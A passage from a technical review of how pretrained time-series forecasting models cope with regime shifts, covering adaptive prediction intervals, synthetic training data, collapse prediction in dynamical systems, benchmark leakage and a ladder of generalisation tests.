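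A larger step size shortens the run of misses. At 0.05, the interval becomes unbounded after three misses. But two chance misses in a row during a quiet stretch would then cut the allowed rate from 10% to 1%, widening the intervals unnecessarily. Updating the set of past errors often works better. If the method uses only the latest 100 errors and also adjusts the allowed rate, the interval widens to about 10 on each side after six misses, compared with 11 if the rate stays fixed at 10%.

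Delayed outcomes make the problem much worse. Suppose the method forecasts 24 steps ahead and the past errors again come only from before the jump. The first 35 outcomes after the jump are all misses, because the method issued their intervals before it had recorded 12 misses. The allowed miss rate falls to −21.5%, and the method issues 238 unbounded intervals in a row.

Most of this trouble arises because the forecast stays at 0. If a one-step forecast instead uses exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.5, its error halves with each new observation. Only the first three outcomes after the jump are likely to be misses, and the allowed rate falls no further than about 7%.

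## Shifts present in the training data and shifts never seen

A model tested on a simulated jump from 0 to 10 may already have trained on similar jumps. Developers often add artificial series to the training data of pretrained models, and some of these series contain level shifts. *Reverso* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator based on the one used for Chronos-2. It starts from a flat line and may add a trend, up to three repeating cycles, noise, isolated outliers and random level shifts. The training procedure for the paper's own model, also called Reverso, turns some series upside down and reverses others in time, so a jump from 0 to 10 can also supply jumps from 0 to −10 and from 10 to 0. According to *SynForecast*, Google's TimesFM trained on about three million artificial series built partly from step functions.

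If a model trained on simulated jumps forecasts similar jumps well, that result is useful to anyone whose series jump in the same way, but it gives little evidence of how the model will handle kinds of change that were not in its training data. Training on jumps also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts of them. For example, Chronos-2 forecast the piecewise-constant series in SimpleTimeBench less accurately than a rule that repeats the last value.

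The mix of changes in the training data also affects reaction time. In the earlier spike calculation, the best average forecast after a first value of 10 was 10 times the probability of a lasting shift. A model trained to minimise squared error on generated series should therefore forecast about 5 if the generator adds shifts and spikes equally often, and about 9 if shifts are nine times as common as spikes. The model trained with more shifts would seem to react much faster in a test that contains only lasting shifts, but it would make larger errors after spikes.

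### Adding and removing shifts in training

A direct way to test whether training on shifts helps would be to train the same model twice, with and without them, and compare the two versions just after a jump. The available evidence is less direct. In *DynLMC*, Vapsi, Liu and colleagues (2026) further trained three existing models on artificial data with several channels, or parallel series. Each channel is a weighted sum of the same hidden series. In the regime-shift version, the weights switch among two to six fixed patterns, which changes how the channels move together.

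A switch can also make a channel's value jump. If two hidden series are at 0 and 10, and the channel's weights change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, its value rises from 2 to 8. But the method is designed to change correlations, and the jump lasts only as long as the hidden series stay apart.

Vapsi and colleagues tested the models on nine standard datasets that cover electricity, traffic, weather, solar power and exchange rates. The last column gives the average percentage change in absolute error across the nine datasets.

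| Model | Datasets with lower error after regime-shift training | Average change in error |
|---|---|---|
| TimePFN | 4 of 9 | −0.3% |
| iTransformer | 9 of 9 | −6.3% |
| Chronos-2 | 3 of 9 | +3.1% |

Each model is compared with itself before the extra training, so part of iTransformer's improvement could come from training for longer. A better comparison is with the same model given extra training on slowly drifting correlations. Training on regime shifts gave lower errors than training on drift on seven of the nine datasets for iTransformer and on five for TimePFN.

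Vapsi and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2 gained less because its original training already included changing relationships between series. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not why its error rose on six datasets. The extra training may have overwritten some of what Chronos-2 had learned from real data. These results are average errors on ordinary benchmarks, so they do not show whether any of the models adapts faster after a shift.

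*SynForecast* includes the reverse experiment. The researchers removed one family of generators at a time from the artificial training data and drew more series from the others to keep the total about the same. They then tested a small neural network and a set of decision trees on real series. Removing the family with heavy-tailed noise and regime switching raised both models' error by about 1%. The researchers call this result provisional because an earlier run with fewer generators found the opposite.

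Even if the 1% is real, it may have little to do with regime shifts. Only one of the three types of process in that family switches between regimes, while the other two produce bursts of volatility or extreme values. The models also received windows of only 8 to 48 observations, depending on the frequency of the data, so many windows would have contained no switch.

### Systems that collapse

Some shifts lead to behaviour that is absent from the training data. In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026) simulated systems that fluctuate irregularly until a parameter passes a critical value, after which they eventually collapse. One is a three-species food chain, in which the parameter is how much of the basic resource the environment can support. Above about 0.99976, the fluctuations continue for a while and then the predator dies out.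 The other systems are a power grid whose voltage can collapse, the Ikeda map, which describes a laser pulse in an optical cavity, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, originally a model of flame fronts.

Zhai and colleagues trained each network at three safe values of the parameter (0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 for the food chain). The network took the parameter and the state of the system as input and learned to forecast the next state. In the test, it received a parameter value beyond the critical point (1.0 for the food chain) and a short stretch of data to start from, then used each forecast as input for the next. It therefore had to predict a collapse from the parameter, without any observations of the collapsed state.

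One study compared Transformers with reservoir computing, which uses a recurrent network with fixed random connections and trains only the output weights. Both methods forecast well at the safe settings. At the test value for the food-chain system, the reservoir's forecast fluctuated for a while and then collapsed, as the real system did, while the Transformer's forecast kept fluctuating.

Zhai and colleagues measured how far off the models were by raising the parameter step by step until each forecast collapsed or the search range ended. They trained 50 copies of each network and ran each copy from 20 starting points.

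| System | True critical value | Reservoir: runs that collapsed | Reservoir: average critical value | Transformer: runs that collapsed | Transformer: average critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 0.99976 | 100% | 0.99986 | 38% | 1.150 |
| Power grid | 2.98983 | 100% | 2.98983 | 0.1% | 3.026 |
| Ikeda map | 1.0027 | 100% | 1.0073 | 0% | none |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 200.04 | 94% | 200.16 | 30% | 200.33 |

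Zhai and colleagues write that the Transformers never predicted a single collapse, which conflicts with their own figure of 38% for the food chain. But those predicted collapses came far too late, on average 0.16 above the highest training value, while the true critical value is only 0.01 above it. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the Transformer was much closer when it predicted a collapse at all, with an average of 2.33 above the highest training value, compared with a true distance of 2.04.

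Zhai and colleagues trained Transformers on more parameter values from the safe range (27 for the food chain, 21 for the power grid and 31 for the Ikeda map), but the forecasts kept fluctuating past the critical point. Changing the size of the network did not help either.

They suggest that the reservoir succeeds because it is itself a dynamical system whose behaviour changes smoothly with the parameter. A Transformer maps a limited window of past values to the next one, and can do this accurately without representing what keeps the system stable. They present this explanation as heuristic. The Transformer may also have learned to give the parameter little weight, because 512 past values already show how the system behaves at a safe setting. Training cannot reduce the parameter's influence on a reservoir as easily, because the reservoir's input weights are fixed.

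Zhai and colleagues also tested two pretrained models on the food chain without further training. PANDA, which had been trained on more than 20,000 artificial chaotic systems, forecast several cycles accurately but could not reliably predict the collapse. Chronos-2 was less accurate in the short term and did not predict the collapse either. These are example forecasts, so they don't show how often the models fail. The researchers leave open whether further training would help.

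### Test data the model may already know

Testing on real events avoids the problem of familiar generators, but the event may be in a pretrained model's training data. *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In the first, the same observations appear in both the training and test data. In the second, the training and test series are different but cover the same period and respond to the same events.

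Researchers traced the datasets used for 22 pretrained models to look for overlap between training and test data. They found no sign that any developer had tested a model on its own training data. But developers often train on datasets that others use for testing, and only 6% of the datasets had never been used to train any of the models. Dataset names don't reliably show whether data overlap. For example, one collection of solar power data exists in versions that cover all US states or only Alabama, at several frequencies, and different developers have used different versions for training and testing.

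The second kind matters especially for regime shifts because a large shock affects many series at once. Meyer and colleagues trained a small Transformer on two versions of a dataset and tested it on the S&P 500 share index in 2020. Both versions contained seven other stock indices, including the Dow Jones and Germany's DAX, but not the S&P 500. One version stopped at the end of 2019, while the other continued to the end of 2020 and so included the pandemic crash.

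Up to 1 May 2020, the average error was 217 index points when the model was trained without the pandemic data and 190 when it was trained with it. This leak reduced the error in eight of ten training runs, by up to 37%, even though the index values that overlapped with the test period made up less than 1% of the training observations. After 1 May, the average errors were almost identical, at 108.3 without the leak and 108.7 with it. The leak helped most during the crash, which is the period when adaptation would be tested. The ten runs differ only in their random starting points and all concern one crash, so they show that this kind of leakage can matter but not how large its effect usually is.

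The same kind of leakage could help to explain Moirai's surprisingly small errors on New Zealand's GDP.

Meyer and colleagues recommend testing only on observations that date from after the training data of every model in the comparison ends. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, did this with 13 forecasting methods and seven groups of series. All the forecasts started on 1 January 2026, after the newest model was released. Pretrained models did best in five groups. The classical Theta method ranked first on electricity data, and the methods could not be distinguished from one another on exchange rates.

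Pretrained models had their largest advantage on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the best one, a version of TimesFM, had 28% less error than the best classical method. Page views make up most of TimesFM's training data. Across all the Wikipedia series, the TimesFM models ranked on average 0.53 places above the Chronos models, compared with 0.09 places on the other series. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that a later test period rules out memorising the test data but doesn't remove the advantage of having trained on data from the same domain.

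The comparison uses the same series for both families of models, so differences in difficulty between series don't affect it. But familiarity with Wikipedia may explain only part of the difference, because TimesFM might also be better suited to series with sudden bursts. Its models ranked better than the Chronos models on spiky air-quality data (average rank 5.8 against 6.2) and slightly worse on smooth weather data (6.0 against 5.8).

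A shift that happens after a model is trained can still be of a familiar kind. If an election in 2026 multiplies a web page's views by ten overnight, that burst cannot be in the training data of a model trained earlier, but thousands of similar bursts may be, and the model may have learned from them how quickly they usually fade. Testing whether a model can handle an unfamiliar domain requires a domain that is missing from its training data, which is difficult to identify when developers publish only a summary of that data.

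Testers can also create the shift during the test. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, propose altering real series according to a stated scenario, such as a surge in demand during a heatwave. The tester records the size, duration and cause of the change, then reports the error separately for each setting. This is a good defence against memorisation, because a model that has seen the original series has not seen the altered version. The change itself may still be familiar, since a level shift added to a real series could closely resemble those in the generator described for Chronos-2.

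### A ladder of tests

How far a test result generalises depends on how the test data differed from the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on simulated series that each contain one level shift. The shift occurs between steps 100 and 200, and its size is between one and five times the standard deviation of the noise. Five tests then support increasingly broad claims.

| Test | Example | What success supports |
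|---|---|---|
| New random draws | The same rules with different noise, shift sizes and change points | The model learned the training distribution and did not just memorise individual series |
| New switching times | Shifts before step 100 or after step 200, and series without a shift | The model responds to the data and does not depend on the training schedule |
| New jump sizes | Shifts of ten standard deviations | The response extends to sizes outside the training range |
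| New kinds of regime | A change in variance, a new seasonal cycle or a different dependence on past values | The model can adapt to these kinds of change without having trained on them |
| Real unseen events | A shock after training ended, in a domain missing from the training data | The model coped with this event under real conditions |

The coin networks that reset every 20 flips would pass the first of these tests but could fail the second.

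Changing the calendar date of a shift may have no effect on a model with a limited context window. With a window of 50 values, a jump at step 101 and a forecast origin at step 110 produce the same input, apart from the noise, as a jump at step 301 and an origin at step 310. Tests should therefore vary the position of the jump within the window and the length of the regimes.

Many pretrained models standardise their input, so a jump size counts as new only if it is new relative to the noise. It helps to separate sizes that fall between those in training from sizes outside their range. A model trained on shifts of one to three and five to seven standard deviations has to interpolate for a shift of four and extrapolate for a shift of ten.

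Handling shifts at new times and of new sizes may require only a simple rule. Exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.5 moves the forecast halfway to the new level after one observation, whatever the size or date of the jump, and it needs no training. A pretrained model should therefore have to beat such rules on spikes and unchanged series as well as on lasting jumps.

The collapse study shows that it can be hard to tell a shift of a new size from a shift to a new kind of regime. Raising the food-chain parameter from 0.98 to 0.99 leaves the system fluctuating, but raising it from 0.99 to 1.0 eventually kills off the predator. A tester who looked only at the parameter values would consider the two steps equally large.

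Testing a model on a new kind of regime requires leaving that kind out of its training data completely. *SynForecast* makes this possible for models trained from scratch. With an existing pretrained model, testers usually cannot confirm that a kind of change was absent from the training data. Even a clear success is evidence only about the kinds of change tested. A model that adapts to a change in variance might still fail when a seasonal cycle appears.

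Zhao and colleagues also want tests to include combinations of changes. In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri brought record demand for heating in Texas while power plants froze and sensors failed. A model might handle a jump in demand or missing readings but fail when both happen together.

Real events include such complications even when the tester hasn't thought of them, but they don't necessarily test everything lower on the ladder. A real shock may be a simple level shift, and a model can pass by luck. A short period after a model's release will also contain few shocks. Simulations complement real events by supplying thousands of shifts of known size.

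### Can history alone be enough?

Dai and colleagues, who proposed Time-to-Recovery, argue that no amount of training can make a model detect an outside intervention that its input does not contain. According to a mathematical result they cite, the error in such cases cannot fall below a minimum that depends on the size and variability of the unobserved intervention.

Suppose a series without noise stands at 0, and at each step an outside event has a 1% chance of moving it permanently to 10. Before the jump, a forecast of 0 has an expected squared error of 1.00 for the next step. The best forecast from history alone is 0.1, which reduces the expected error only to 0.99. A model can learn from broad training that such events happen about once in 100 steps, but this knowledge barely improves its average forecast before the jump.

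After the jump, the first value of 10 is part of the history. A model that has learned that these jumps last can forecast 10 immediately, while a long moving average stays near 0. The limit therefore applies to anticipating the jump, and broad training can still speed up the reaction considerably. Some interventions are also partly predictable from history, as when a central bank raises interest rates after a period of high inflation. In that case, only the unpredictable part sets the limit.

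Dai and colleagues' second objection also concerns the reaction. They argue that series from different fields can look the same but follow different rules, so a universal model has to average incompatible forecasts. Their example is the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. In a financial series the trend might continue, while in a machine the values might rise more slowly as they approach a target of 10.

The example does not quite work, because five values without noise are enough to tell the two cases apart. Under the rule given for the machine, the distance to the target shrinks by the same fraction at each step, so a series that starts 1, 2 continues 2.9, 3.7, 4.4. With noise or a shorter history, the two cases could be indistinguishable, and a model would then do best to give some probability to both. A longer window or a label that names the field could show which one applies.

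One reply to the argument about interventions is to give the model more information. Dai and colleagues propose doing this with a system in which one component turns outside information into a signal, a second decides which regime applies, and a third makes the forecast. In *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, Pan and Ezzat (2026) found that the accuracy of pretrained models depended critically on this kind of added information. The models often beat general-purpose methods but did not consistently beat methods designed for electricity prices.

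But an input helps only if the model has learned how it affects the system. In the collapse study, the Transformers received the parameter that caused the collapse, and most still forecast that the fluctuations would continue. The reservoirs received the same information and predicted the collapse, so the input was sufficient for at least one kind of model.

The other reply is that broad training gives a model experience of many shifts. Dai and colleagues accept that pretraining helps when a series has little history, but expect a small model trained on the series itself to do better once there is plenty of data. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's results, however, the best pretrained model had a lower average error in all seven groups than the best of three models trained on the data in question. But those averages cover whole test periods, and the comparison did not include small models that keep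 retraining after a change.
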